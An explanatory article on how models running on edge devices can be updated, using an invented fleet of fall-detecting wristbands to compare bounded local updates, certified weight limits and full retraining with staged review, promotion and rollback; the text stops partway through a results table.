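# Updating models on edge devices: bounded local updates, full retraining and the review of small changes

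## Two routes for changing a model that is already in use

An edge device, such as a phone, wearable, camera or vehicle, runs a machine-learning model where the data are collected instead of in a data centre. For example, a smartwatch that detects falls contains both the motion sensor and the model, so it keeps working when the network fails. A fleet is all the devices that run versions of the same model.

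The model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples with known answers. On the device, the weights stay fixed while the model turns sensor readings into a score, such as the probability that the last few seconds contained a fall. The version whose outputs the device currently uses is called the active model. Changing the model requires further training, which produces a candidate, a new version whose outputs the device does not use yet. Promotion makes the candidate the active model, and a rollback returns the device to an earlier version if the promotion turns out to be a mistake.

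In a bounded update, the device uses its own data to adjust some of the model's weights, within preset limits on which weights may change, how far and how often. In retraining, the developer trains much or all of the model again, usually off the device and on data pooled from many users, and people evaluate the result before release. A bounded update is faster and takes less computation than retraining, but it uses far less data.

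### An invented fleet of wristbands

What follows uses one invented example throughout. A company has sold 10,000 wristbands that detect falls. Each runs a 1 MB model with one million weights, stored at one byte each. The last layer, which produces the fall score, has 2,000 weights. The wristband keeps a trainable copy of these at four bytes each, 8 KB in all, because training changes weights in steps too small for a single byte to record. Each device collects 60 labelled events a month, so the fleet collects 600,000 a month. A labelled event is a stretch of sensor readings together with the right answer (fall or no fall).

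The wearers supply the labels, as they do in a real system that Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*. They built a fall detector for an ordinary smartwatch and phone. When it registers a fall, the watch shows the question "Did you Fall?" and stores the answer with the readings. Sixty labels a month means two such questions a day. Some of the study's older participants got about that many in three hours of wear with the better of two models.

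Very few of the 60 will be falls. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* reports that real falls are so rare that researchers struggle to record them. A wearer who falls once a year would supply one fall among 720 labelled events. A better detector also collects fewer labels that could be used to improve it. The phone system in that study detected 73% of the falls that users reported and raised one false alarm in 46 days, so a prompt attached to it would yield hardly any labels.

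### Why a good model gets worse

A model that passed every test at release can get worse even if its weights stay the same, because its inputs change. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), which describes a quality-assurance process for machine-learning projects, notes that sensors age and their readings shift. New hardware also changes the inputs. *Transfer Learning on Small Datasets for Improved Fall Detection* compares three wrist-worn devices whose accelerometers differ in sampling frequency, unit and axis orientation, so the same fall produces different numbers on each.

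For a model on a wristband, the biggest change may be a new wearer. Yasmin and colleagues trained their first model on data from 16 students aged 23 to 33, who fell onto an air mattress and performed eight everyday activities such as washing hands and sweeping the floor. Four people over 60 then used the model at home for three hours a day, and it gave them between 15 and 21 false alarms daily. The model was working as built, but its training data had no examples of their movements.

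In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how common such decline is. They paired four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, air traffic and finance. For each pair they simulated 20,000 releases, training on one year of data and then comparing the error at a later date with the error at release. Quality fell with age in 91% of the 128 pairs, even though they chose datasets without abrupt changes. On one dataset a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. So a developer who watches only the inputs will not know when a particular model needs attention. These models forecast quantities such as temperatures and flight delays, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how often a fall detector would decline.

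Medical software is a closer comparison. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models. All four had met their acceptance criteria, but all four got worse. For the system that predicted deterioration in hospital inpatients, AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened sooner and by more. The calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months, when AUROC had barely changed, and later to 0.71. This decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients, although an observational study of four systems cannot establish the cause. The outcomes needed to measure accuracy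 arrived between a day and eight weeks after the prediction.

Wristband labels come back within minutes, but they can leave out missed falls. A false alarm prompts a question that the wearer answers, whereas a missed fall produces no label unless the wearer reports it. Yasmin and colleagues provided a button for reporting these falls, but someone who has fallen badly may be unable to press it.

### What small devices can learn so far

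*What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in TinyML, most of them from after 2023. TinyML is machine learning for microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers with roughly a megabyte of working memory or less. The survey sorts the works by what happens to the data once the device is in use.

In the single-change case, the data change once, at installation, and then stay the same, as when a speaker has to recognise a wake word chosen by its owner or a wristband is put on a new wrist. Under concept drift, the data keep changing and old knowledge loses its value, as when a pressure sensor slowly loses its calibration. In continual learning, new kinds of data appear while the old ones still matter. For example, a wearer who starts using a walking frame still climbs stairs, and the model has to recognise both activities. Drift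 and continual learning have the same mathematical definition in the survey, but they differ in whether the model may forget. A developer has to settle that before letting a device train, because it cannot be determined from the sensor readings alone.

Pavan and colleagues see no advantage in learning on the device if nothing changes after release, because collecting more labelled data and retraining offline is more reliable. If something does change, learning on the device faces three constraints: labels are scarce, nobody can validate the finished solution before it starts operating, and memory is tight. The frozen part of a model can stay in permanent storage, but everything else that training needs must fit into working memory at once, including the stored examples. These are often the largest item, and many papers leave them out of their memory figures. The standard microcontrollers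 in the survey have between 60 and 512 KB of working memory, which is too little to hold the million weights of the wristband's model, let alone train them, although the model's last layer fits easily.

Most designs therefore freeze a large feature extractor, the part that turns raw readings into useful patterns, and train only a small classifier on top. Researchers have found ways to train whole networks with fewer resources, but among the systems that learn once after installation, none built for a real application trains the full network on the device. Applications that adapt to continuing change are even rarer. The survey found only sensor calibration for concept drift, and only brain-machine interfaces and activity recognition for continual learning. The projects that reached real use had planned from the start where their labels would come from, such as a few recordings by the user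 or a second sensor that supplies the answer.

Testing is the least settled part. The model that will run on the device does not yet exist when the developer tests, so researchers evaluate the learning procedure instead, by running it on a recorded stream of data and measuring the results. After one month of bounded updates, the wristband company would have 10,000 different models in use, and nobody would have tested any of them individually.

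### How the routes compare

For the wristbands, the differences look like this.

| | Bounded update | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 60 labelled events a month from one wearer | Up to 600,000 a month from 10,000 wearers |
| Weights that change | At most 2,000 (0.2%) | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Computing | The wristband's own processor and battery | The developer's servers |
| Delay | Little beyond the time to collect events | Time to collect, train, evaluate and distribute |
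| Reversal | Restore the old 8 KB, if the wristband kept it | Restore or download the old 1 MB model |
| Who decides | Whoever set the limits, in advance | Reviewers who have results for this candidate |

The strongest argument for local training is that the readings never leave the device on the wrist, which the data row does not make clear. The textbook chapter *On-Device Learning* gives privacy as one of four motives, along with personalisation, operation without a connection and lower server costs. It also gives drawbacks, namely that there is no central point from which to measure performance and that devices in the fleet behave differently because they run different versions. Some products combine the two routes. Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning, in which phones train locally and send weight changes instead of typed text to a server, which combines the changes into one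 shared model.

Retraining is also less manual than the last row may suggest. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, found that they had automated training but still read the validation results themselves and supervised each step of the promotion by hand. Much of the delay in retraining occurs because people want to check the model before releasing it. With a bounded update, the person responsible makes the decision months earlier, when setting the limits, and sees none of the data.

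### What delay costs and what it buys

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the right schedule as depending on the resources retraining takes, the harm mistakes do and how the model will perform in future. Performance can drop sharply while a model waits for retraining. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), detectors with training data from July and early August caught only 60 to 75% of malicious files in some October weeks, while detectors with September data caught more than 95%. Malware is an extreme case, since its writers work to evade detection, and even there the decline was uneven. In one dataset, the older detectors were catching more than 80% again by late November. But for the older wearers with 15 or more false alarms a day, a three-month review would mean well over a thousand false alarms each, and many would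 stop wearing the watch before it ended.

However, occasional updates can work almost as well as constant ones. In *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026) simulated a small device that sends its most informative images to a nearby server, which retrains the model. They added noise, fog, frost or brightness to the images to imitate changing conditions. Sending a new model after every batch of images worked best, and never updating the model worked worst. Sending a new model only when a statistical test detected a shift came close to the best result with 74 updates in 755 batches, even though the test missed 15 of 54 shifts and gave 35 false alarms. Sending the same number of updates at random times did worse. The simulation assumes that correct labels arrive in time, and it includes no review between training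 and release. Still, a developer who needs a tenth as many updates can spend longer on each one, which weakens the case for continuous local training wherever a connection exists.

The second half of the fall-detection study shows how review can help. After ten students had used the system at home for three days, Yasmin and colleagues pooled the feedback and trained four new versions that differed only in how much ordinary movement they added to the data. The version with all of it had a precision (the share of alarms that are real falls) of 0.99. But its recall (the share of real falls that trigger an alarm) was only 0.54, because the more than 23,000 ordinary samples far outnumbered the 650 falls. The team released the version with no added movement, which had a recall of 0.93. Four other people over 60 then used it and had two to four false alarms a day.

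Two groups of four are too small to measure the improvement with any confidence, but the older users did benefit from feedback that other people had given, which a bounded update cannot offer. The whole cycle took days, so pooled retraining can be fast when the fleet is small. The faulty version never reached users because somebody compared four candidates and looked at recall. The engineers interviewed in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier study, wanted validation as early as possible because errors become harder to handle once users see them.

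### Small changes and large effects

Giving every bounded update that kind of attention is impractical. If each of the 10,000 wristbands updates once a month and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take almost 1,700 hours a month, or about ten full-time jobs. So developers often match the review to the size of the change. A small change gets light review, which consists of automatic checks with no separate human decision. A large change gets full review, in which people who didn't make the change evaluate the whole model and decide whether to approve it.

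The number of weights an update changes determines how much data has to be sent and how much computing the update needs, but it may not predict the effect on the alarms. If one of the last layer's 2,000 weights is a bias, a constant added to every fall score, then lowering that one weight out of the model's million far enough stops the wristband's alarms completely. A retraining run might shift all million weights slightly and leave almost every output as it was.

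An update can also do damage when the data contain no outliers. The fault that cut recall to 0.54 came from training data with too few falls, and a wristband training on its own 60 events has the same imbalance, but worse. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* asks for a new evaluation of every update before deployment and makes no exception for small ones. With 10,000 models changing separately, that evaluation has to be automatic, and it is limited by the examples available. If this month's 60 events include no fall, they cannot show whether the new weights would still detect one.

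## Setting limits on what a device may change by itself

Nobody can examine 10,000 wristband models by hand every month, so the developer has to set limits on updates in advance that a small processor can check. These can restrict which weights change, how far they move and how much the outputs shift. They can also set how many examples the device needs before an update, how long it waits between updates and when a local change expires.

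### Which weights may change

The simplest limit is a list of the weights that training may change. For the wristband, the shortest useful list contains only the last layer's bias. Lowering the bias would spare the wearer some false alarms, but the wristband would also miss more falls, because changing a constant cannot help it tell sweeping from falling. If the whole last layer may change, training can reduce the influence of the movement patterns that sweeping produces, but it cannot add new patterns, because the frozen layers compute them.

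An adapter is a small set of added weights that can change how layers before the last one behave while the original weights stay fixed. Suppose one of the wristband's middle layers is a table of 500 by 500, or 250,000 weights. The adapter could be two tables, 500 by 2 and 2 by 500, whose product the device adds to the layer. It has only 2,000 weights, as many as the last layer, but can change the effect of all 250,000 original weights. Deleting it restores the original model. Its main drawback is the memory needed for training, because the device has to carry errors back through every layer after the adapter and keep those layers' intermediate results.

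Memory is also why most devices restrict training today. Pavan and colleagues rate the memory needs of bias-only and last-layer training as low, sparse training (which updates only the most important weights or channels) as medium, and training everything as high. The textbook chapter *On-Device Learning* describes a device that ranks layers and channels and picks those it can update with its data, processor and memory. None of these criteria measures the harm an update could do. Training only a few weights narrows what an update can learn and makes it easy to undo, but it doesn't limit how much each of those weights can change.

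### How far the weights may move

A distance limit deals with that. Let u be the proposed change, the new weights minus the old ones. For the last layer this is a list of 2,000 differences, and its length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length is greater than the limit d, the device scales the change back to length d:

u′ = u × d / ‖u‖

A change to a layer that is longer than the limit d is shortened to d but keeps its direction, and a change within the limit is left as it is. It helps to express lengths as a fraction of the length of the layer's weight vector, so that d = 0.01 allows a change of up to 1%.

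How far the model can drift over many updates depends on which version the device measures from. If it measures from the previous version, each update can add another d. After k such updates, the total drift reaches k × d if they all point the same way. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and the total is about √k × d, because the squares of the lengths add up instead of the lengths. The device can instead measure from the anchor, the last version that passed full review. It then applies the formula to the whole difference between the new weights and the anchor's, so the total drift never exceeds d.

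| Updates (d = 0.01) | From the previous version, same direction | From the previous version, random directions | From the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | about 0.03 | at most 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | about 0.10 | at most 0.01 |

A drift of 1.00 means the total change is as large as the layer's original weights, which is enough to set them all to zero. A wristband updated weekly could reach that point in under two years without any update exceeding the 1% limit. The random case is probably too optimistic for fall detection. A wearer's events include hardly any falls, so training is likely to push the scores down month after month.

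Measuring distance from the anchor takes another 8 KB to store a copy of the anchor's last layer. A more serious drawback is that once the weights reach the limit, they can still change but cannot move further from the anchor, even if the wearer now walks quite differently. If the limit is a distance d from the anchor, a single update can also move the weights by as much as 2d, from one side of the permitted region to the other, so a developer who wants gradual change should limit the size of each update as well.

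A limit on the total length of an update allows all of the change to fall on one weight. Giving each weight its own interval prevents this, and the intervals together form a box around the anchor. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes such intervals from the file format of language models. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 levels, and every value in a small range around a level rounds to that level. The method lets a weight move only within its range, so rounding the updated model reproduces the released file. Liu, Lu and colleagues checked this on models with up to 24 billion weights. Anyone can withdraw an update by subtracting it. The experiments cover only 4-bit files, whereas the wristband stores each weight as one of 256 levels, so its ranges would be about a sixteenth as wide.

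Their results also show that a box fills up over successive tasks, because each new task began where the last one had ended. In the smaller models, each task reduced the distance to the nearest wall to between 0.78 and 0.85 of what it had been. They estimate that such a model can absorb only two to three and a half times what it learned from the first task. It eventually stops learning, even though it still passes every check on the limits. Rounding the updated weights again makes room for more learning, but it produces a different file, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.80 points on four standard tests. A wristband would then need a new anchor and another full review.

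Keeping a model's weights within set ranges does not guarantee that the model will work. In one run, training had failed before Liu and colleagues clipped the weights back into their ranges, and clipping did not repair the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.1 million, while a released model scored about 11 on one collection of text and 29 on another. Liu and colleagues do not claim that tests of the released model remain valid after an update.

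### How much the outputs may shift

The device can measure the effect of an update directly by using a fixed test batch of recorded events that the developer ships with the model. The wristband scores these events with the anchor's weights and with the new ones, and it discards the update if the results differ too much. This catches small weight changes that have large effects. The batch also includes falls, which the wearer's own data almost never contain.

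The check needs little storage or computation when only the last layer can change, because the wristband can store that layer's inputs, about 2 KB for each event, instead of the raw readings. A batch of 100 recorded falls takes 200 KB of permanent storage, and scoring it takes 200,000 multiplications. But with only 100 falls, a model that had stopped detecting 3% of all falls would still pass a "no losses" test about one time in twenty, and the test doesn't cover kinds of falls that are missing from the batch.

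If the last layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, the distance limit also caps the change in the raw score, which cannot exceed the length of the weight change multiplied by the length of the input. An update within a 1% limit can therefore change the alarm decision only for events that scored fairly close to the threshold. This protects the detection of clear falls, but a wearer whose sweeping scores far above the threshold will keep getting false alarms.

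Deeper layers have no such simple rule. Liu and colleagues tried to predict the output shift from the Fisher information, a common estimate of how strongly each weight affects the outputs. Their simplified version, which treats every weight separately, underestimated the shift by a factor of 16 to 383. A device that trains deeper layers should therefore measure the shift on real examples.

### Examples, waiting times and expiry

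Sixty events are too few to determine the 2,000 weights in the last layer. Unless some of the events are nearly identical, the layer can fit any 60 answers exactly, including wrong ones, so a perfect result on the training events is little evidence that the update is correct. Adjusting a single bias takes far fewer examples. The more weights a device may change, the more examples it should collect first.

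Existing systems differ widely in the minimum number of examples they need before an update. Some of the speech systems that Pavan and colleagues survey learn from one to five labelled examples per class. Many other systems update after every example, which saves memory but takes more labels overall. One brain-machine interface trains only when its accuracy drops below a threshold, and two other systems wait until a test detects a change in the data. A fall detector should count each class separately, because a total of 60 examples can all be ordinary movements.

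A waiting time between updates gives wearers a chance to notice a problem before the next change. If the device measures distance from the previous version, the waiting time also sets the maximum drift per year, which at d = 0.01 is 0.52 for weekly updates and 0.12 for monthly ones. If it measures distance from an anchor, the waiting time only determines how quickly the device can reach its limit. Long waits prolong the false alarms. Frequent updates drain the battery, but nobody seems to know by how much. Pavan and colleagues found no reports of energy use for systems that adapt to continuing drift.

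An expiry date returns the device to the anchor unless recent examples still support the local change. A wearer with a broken leg may use crutches for six weeks, after which an adaptation to crutches is wrong, or somebody else may start wearing the device. Expiry inconveniences people whose movements stay the same, since they lose a useful change and have to answer the questions again. The device can avoid some of this by comparing the local version with the anchor on the latest events before removing it. When the developer ships a retrained feature extractor, however, the device must discard the old local weights whatever the comparison shows, because their inputs no longer have the same meaning.

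### A region in which every model passes

A check on a fixed batch can reject an update only after the device has trained it, and the distance d = 0.01 is a guess. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the limit before any update. They look for a region of weights in which every model meets a chosen requirement. The device can then train on any data with any method, as long as the final weights are inside the region.

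The developer begins with a specification, which consists of a measurable property and a threshold. For the wristband, the specification could be that the model detects at least 90% of falls. The current weights must already meet it. The paper uses the term "locally invariant domain" for a connected region that contains the current weights and where every point meets the specification. A region containing only the current weights would qualify but would allow no changes, so the aim is to find the largest such region. Because searching over all possible shapes is intractable, the main version of the method uses a box with one interval per weight.

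To check a box, the method uses interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest values each layer can produce when every weight may lie anywhere in its interval. For example, suppose the last layer has only two inputs and raises an alarm for any score above zero. A recorded fall has the inputs 3 and 1, and the weights are 0.5 and −0.4, so the score is 0.5 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.1. If each weight may move by up to 0.2, the lowest possible score is 0.3 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.3, so every model in the box detects this fall. If each may move by up to 0.3, the lowest score is −0.1, and some model in the box could miss it.

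With several classes, the worst case combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for all the others. The share of examples the model still classifies correctly in this case is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the entire box. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the model normally.

The search for a large box rewards wider intervals and applies a penalty when the guarantee drops below the threshold. The penalty counts for more the longer the box breaks the specification. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it a poor guide for small adjustments, so the search uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A final check then uses the true accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that left the most room for learning a new task appeared early in the search, and that later growth mostly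 widened the intervals of weights that hardly mattered. They therefore save several boxes during the search and stop it early.

During an update, the device trains as usual, but after every step it resets any weight outside its allowed interval to the nearest end of that interval. If the model has to meet several specifications, each weight must stay where the intervals from all of them overlap.

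The developer computes one box around the shared anchor, and each wristband stores both ends of 2,000 intervals, which take up 16 KB. Clamping takes two comparisons per weight. The certificate then applies to all 10,000 local models, so the developer doesn't have to test each one separately.

### What the experiments reached

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified small networks. For handwritten digits, they used two convolutional layers with eight channels each and one final layer, and the model learned five pairs of digits one after another. For photographs, they used ResNet18, a standard image network, but only its final classifier could change after the first task. For hate speech and for sentiment in several languages, they trained a single layer on the frozen outputs of large language models. So the method has worked with large models only where most of the model stays fixed, as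 in the wristband.

They compared the certified method with ordinary training and with four methods meant to prevent forgetting. One of these, InterContiNet, also confines weights to intervals, but its intervals tended to shrink until the model could barely learn. The certified method was generally competitive in the digit and photograph tests, but it sometimes learned the new task slightly less well in the language tests. The guaranteed minimum accuracy was often well below the model's actual accuracy, as expected from a worst-case calculation.

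How much the model could learn depended heavily on whether the researchers had data from the next task in advance. In one digit test, a model confined to an ordinary box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on its next task. With a small sample of that task, the researchers could freeze 82.5% of the weights and leave free the ones the task needed, which raised accuracy to 0.73. Freezing 95% lowered accuracy to 0.07 or less. Without the sample, the best result was 0.39. These figures varied a lot between runs, but the gap is large. A wristband company could take its sample from the feedback of earlier wearers.

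On server hardware, two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the certified method and 16 seconds with ordinary training. The search for the box took 13 of the 43 seconds, and the developer has to do it only once for each anchor.

### What a certificate does not cover

The calculation covers the recorded examples. To extend it to new events from the same source, the developer must subtract a safety margin of √(ln(1/β) / 2N), where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points for 60 examples, 4.8 points for 650 and 1.2 points for 10,000. A company with 650 recorded falls, the number in the fall-detection study by Yasmin and colleagues, would have to certify 94.8% on its recordings to promise 90% on new events. The formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of future events and that the developer kept them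 out of training. No margin corrects for an unrepresentative sample, such as students dropping onto an air mattress to stand in for people over 60 falling.

An update that stays within the box can still change any behaviour the specification does not cover. If the specification covers only the share of falls detected, a model that raises an alarm at every step meets it. Overall accuracy would be an even worse choice, because with one fall in 720 events, a model that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. The wristband needs separate specifications for missed falls and false alarms, and an update must then stay inside both boxes, which leaves less room to learn. The certificate also does not guarantee that an update will help the wearer.

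Depth is the main technical obstacle. The calculated bounds get looser with every layer, so a small interval in an early layer produces a very wide range of possible outputs. This leaves the early layers of a deep network almost frozen.

### Softer methods

Most work on forgetting relies on heuristics, which discourage harmful changes without ruling them out. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the training error:

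total error = error on new data + λ × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is a weight, aᵢ is its value in the anchor, Fᵢ is its estimated importance for earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger for changes to important weights, but a strong enough signal in the new data can still change them. Another method, learning without forgetting, trains the model to keep giving the old model's answers on the new data. In the timing test by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, each method took about 15 seconds, no longer than ordinary training.

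*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) compared EWC with a certified box for programs that choose actions. In one test, programs learned to cross a small frozen lake without falling into a hole, then learned a second lake with the holes in other places. The programs mastered the second lake under every method. When they returned to the first lake, all ten programs trained inside the box avoided the holes, compared with six of ten trained with EWC and one of ten trained with no limit. The EWC programs still chose safely at 94% of the dangerous positions on average, but one wrong step is enough to fall in. In a second game, the programs followed safe routes under all the methods. The proof needs a complete list of dangerous positions and unsafe moves, which is easy to write for a 16-square grid but which nobody could write for the movements of a human arm.

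Rehearsal, which mixes older examples into the training data, has stronger support. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model retained 19.3% of its first task after five later updates, and rehearsal raised this to 84.8%. They also found that a model can memorise a fixed set of rehearsal examples and then do worse than with no rehearsal. The recorded falls on a wristband would be such a set. They are still worth using because the wearer supplies so few, but the device has to test the updated model on falls outside that set.

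Rehearsal and hard limits also work together, as they did in that experiment. Rehearsal makes a good update more likely, and the hard limits contain the damage from a bad one.

### A limit policy for the wristbands

The settings below are invented and would need trials before use.

| Limit | Setting | What the wristband does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The last layer only | Leaves all other weights frozen |
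| Distance | Within a box certified for missed falls and false alarms, and at most 1% from the anchor in total | Clamps each weight, then scales the change back |
| Outputs | No loss among 100 recorded falls that the anchor detects | Discards the update if it loses one |
| Examples | 30 confirmed false alarms from at least 14 different days, mixed with 100 other recorded falls | Keeps collecting until it has enough |
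| Waiting time | 30 days since the last update | Postpones training |
| Expiry | After 180 days, or when a new anchor arrives | Returns to the anchor |

Clamping and scaling both move weights only towards the anchor, so meeting one distance limit cannot break the other. The 14-day requirement matters for people with many false alarms, who could otherwise reach 30 in a weekend of housework and train the wristband on little else. The two sets of recorded falls take up 400 KB of permanent storage, far more than the box and the copy of the anchor. The developer could shrink them if space is short.

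The wristband should also report how much of its 1% limit it has used. If it reaches the limit three times in a row and the false alarms continue, more local training is unlikely to help, and the wearer needs a retrained model.

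## Keeping a locally trained candidate inactive until it is reviewed

A wristband's model can get worse even if training stays within every limit in the policy, because the limits are rough and the tests cover only recorded events. Training should therefore produce a candidate that the wristband stores but does not use. The old fall detector keeps running in the meantime, so a bad candidate does no harm if a person or an automatic check finds the fault before promotion.

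### From a copy to a switch

The wristband first copies the 8 KB of active last-layer weights to a separate area of storage, and the training program changes only the copy. Many microcontrollers have a memory protection unit, which can stop the training program from writing to the active weights.

When training ends, the wristband saves the candidate together with a record. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record for robot skills, which lists the version, the version it came from, its permissions, its test results and its history of activations and rollbacks. That record has no separate field for the training data. The wristband's record needs one because the data exist nowhere else. It should also include a checksum, a short number computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes.

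If the developer ships a new anchor while a candidate is waiting, the candidate's local weights don't carry over to the new feature extractor. The wristband should therefore reject any candidate whose parent is no longer the active version.

The checks on the finished candidate come next and can include a shadow run, in which the candidate scores live readings while the wristband uses only the active model's outputs. Because both versions share the frozen layers, the candidate adds only about 2,000 multiplications to the roughly one million that the wristband already performs for each score.

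The candidate then waits for a decision. The decision should contain the candidate's checksum and a signature that proves who made the decision. The checksum prevents approval of one candidate from releasing another.

A power cut during the switch must leave the wristband with either the old version or the new one, never a mixture. Copying the new weights over the old ones can't guarantee this, because the battery could run out after 5 of the 8 KB. It is safer to leave both versions in place and change a pointer, a small entry that records which area the wristband should read. The wristband writes each new pointer beside the old one, with a higher serial number and its own checksum. At start-up it uses the valid pointer with the highest number, so a half-written pointer has no effect.

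The old version stays in its storage area so that the device can roll back to it. Storing the active, candidate, previous and anchor weights takes 32 KB in total. If the whole model is retrained, each extra version takes another megabyte.

### Who may promote a candidate

Qin and colleagues define eight states for a candidate. The last column below applies them to the wristband.

| State | Meaning | Who or what may put a candidate there |
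|---|---|---|
| Registered | Stored with its record | The training program |
| Validated | Passed the checks that need no test run | Checking software |
| Sandboxed | Finished tests in isolation, on recorded events | Checking software |
| Shadowed | Finished a shadow run | Checking software |
| Active | In use | The promotion program, after a decision by an authorised person or rule |
| Demoted | Held back because the evidence was unclear | Checking software or a reviewer |
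| Rejected | Barred from promotion | A failed check, a reviewer or an expiry date |
| Rolled back | Withdrawn after promotion | Monitoring software or the developer |

A successful candidate passes through the first five states in order. A demoted candidate can return to the sandbox or the shadow run, but it cannot go straight into use.

The training program has the most limited permissions in this arrangement. It can create a candidate but cannot change a test result or move the pointer. Without that separation, a fault in training could also disable the check meant to catch it.

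Who decides whether to activate a candidate can depend on where the device works. In the framework by Qin and colleagues, a candidate that goes live automatically in a simulation may need human approval on a robot that works beside people. For 10,000 wristbands, most decisions will have to come from a rule the developer wrote in advance. Holding the candidate back is worthwhile even then, because the finished weights can be tested while the old ones remain in use.

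### Directories, firmware slots and working copies

A device with a file system can keep a new model inactive using only three directories. *Edge AI Models*, a guide from Mender, which supplies an update system for Linux devices, describes this setup for a voice assistant. The assistant reads its models only from a directory named "current". A new model goes into "staging", where a script checks it without touching the running system. The commit step saves the old files in "backup", stops the assistant, puts the new model in "current" and restarts the assistant. If the assistant doesn't recover, the script reports an error and the update software restores the backup. The guide's models arrive from a server, but a local training program could also write to "staging".

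The script changes the settings by writing a temporary file and renaming it, so a power cut cannot leave the settings file half written. However, the model is in a separate file, so a power cut between the two changes could leave a new model with old settings. Keeping all of a version's files in one directory, and switching a single link to that directory, avoids this.

The checks in the guide show that the software runs, which is weak evidence that the model works well. For example, a fall detector that never raises an alarm would pass every check of this kind. Before installing a language model, the script checks that the file exists and is at least 100 MB. After the restart, it tries up to five times to get a response from the model's server. As printed, that loop doesn't report an error after the fifth failure, so a server that runs but never responds would pass.

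Smaller devices often use two firmware slots, each large enough for the complete software and its model. Suppose the wristband runs from slot A. It writes the new version to slot B, marks B for one trial and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs before everything else, clears the mark and starts B. If B works, its software writes a confirmation and B becomes permanent. If B freezes, a watchdog timer restarts the wristband, and the bootloader returns to A because there is no confirmation. MCUboot, an open-source bootloader for microcontrollers, supports this kind of trial.

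The wearer depends on the new version during the trial, so the trial has to come after the review and cannot replace it. If the wristband confirms B as soon as it starts, it may keep a model that misses falls, but if it waits a week to count false alarms, a battery that runs out on the third day will undo a good update. The wristband could confirm B once it has scored the recorded falls correctly and rely on monitoring to catch faults that appear later. The two slots hold only two versions, so storing the next candidate erases the one that a rollback would need.

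The learning system in *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) applies all learning to a working copy and answers users from a committed version. A commit command tests the working copy and promotes it if it passes. A reset command discards the working copy, and a rollback command returns to an earlier committed version.

The commit command scores the working copy and the active version on recent labelled examples never used in training, and promotes the working copy only if it scores strictly higher. This rule can block useful updates after conditions change. If the test examples come partly from the old conditions and partly from the new, an adapted model and an outdated one can get the same score, which leaves the outdated one in use indefinitely. To address this, Xie lets the operator restrict both training and testing to the latest examples. The system also compares the active version's recent score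 with its score at promotion, and treats a large drop as a sign that it needs new training.

Each version has its own store of training data, and the system trains every candidate from scratch on that store. Anyone who has the store can reproduce the version, and the data behind a rejected candidate stay out of the versions in use. This is practical because SoftModel's models are only kilobytes in size. The wristband could retrain its last layer from the anchor in the same way, but at about 2 KB per event, a year of labelled events would take up 1.4 MB, more than the whole model.

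The test is a light review. Xie claims only that no promoted version scored below its predecessor on the examples available at the time, and assumes that operators are honest, though they may be careless. On a wristband, the test would need to include recorded falls as well as the wearer's own events.

### A trial on a simulated robot arm

Qin and colleagues tested the whole sequence on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They prepared 42 candidates, 14 for each skill. Eighteen were harmless and 24 had planted faults. Every candidate faced four compatibility checks:

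- The interface check asks whether the rest of the robot's software can still call the skill.
- The policy check asks whether the existing safety rules cover everything the new version may do.
- The behaviour check compares the two versions' success, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries.
- The recovery check asks whether the robot can still recognise a failure, stop safely and return to the old version.

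An updated grasping skill illustrates the recovery check. It succeeds more often than before, but it uses 40% more force and no longer checks its alignment first. Every grasp stays within the force limit, so the skill passes the ordinary safety rules. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so the robot may be unable to recover from a failed grasp.

The checks rejected 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and none of the harmless ones. The interface, policy and behaviour checks each stopped six. The recovery check stopped none, because the one planted fault that weakened recovery was too mild to reach its threshold. Later stages caught the remaining six.

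In the main experiment, the researchers compared three strategies over six rounds of upgrades and repeated the comparison 15 times under different random conditions. One strategy, direct upgrading, put every candidate into use immediately. Another, governed upgrading, used the four checks, a sandbox, a shadow run, monitoring and rollback. The table shows the results of the last round.

| | Never upgrading | Direct upgrading | Governed upgrading |
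|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
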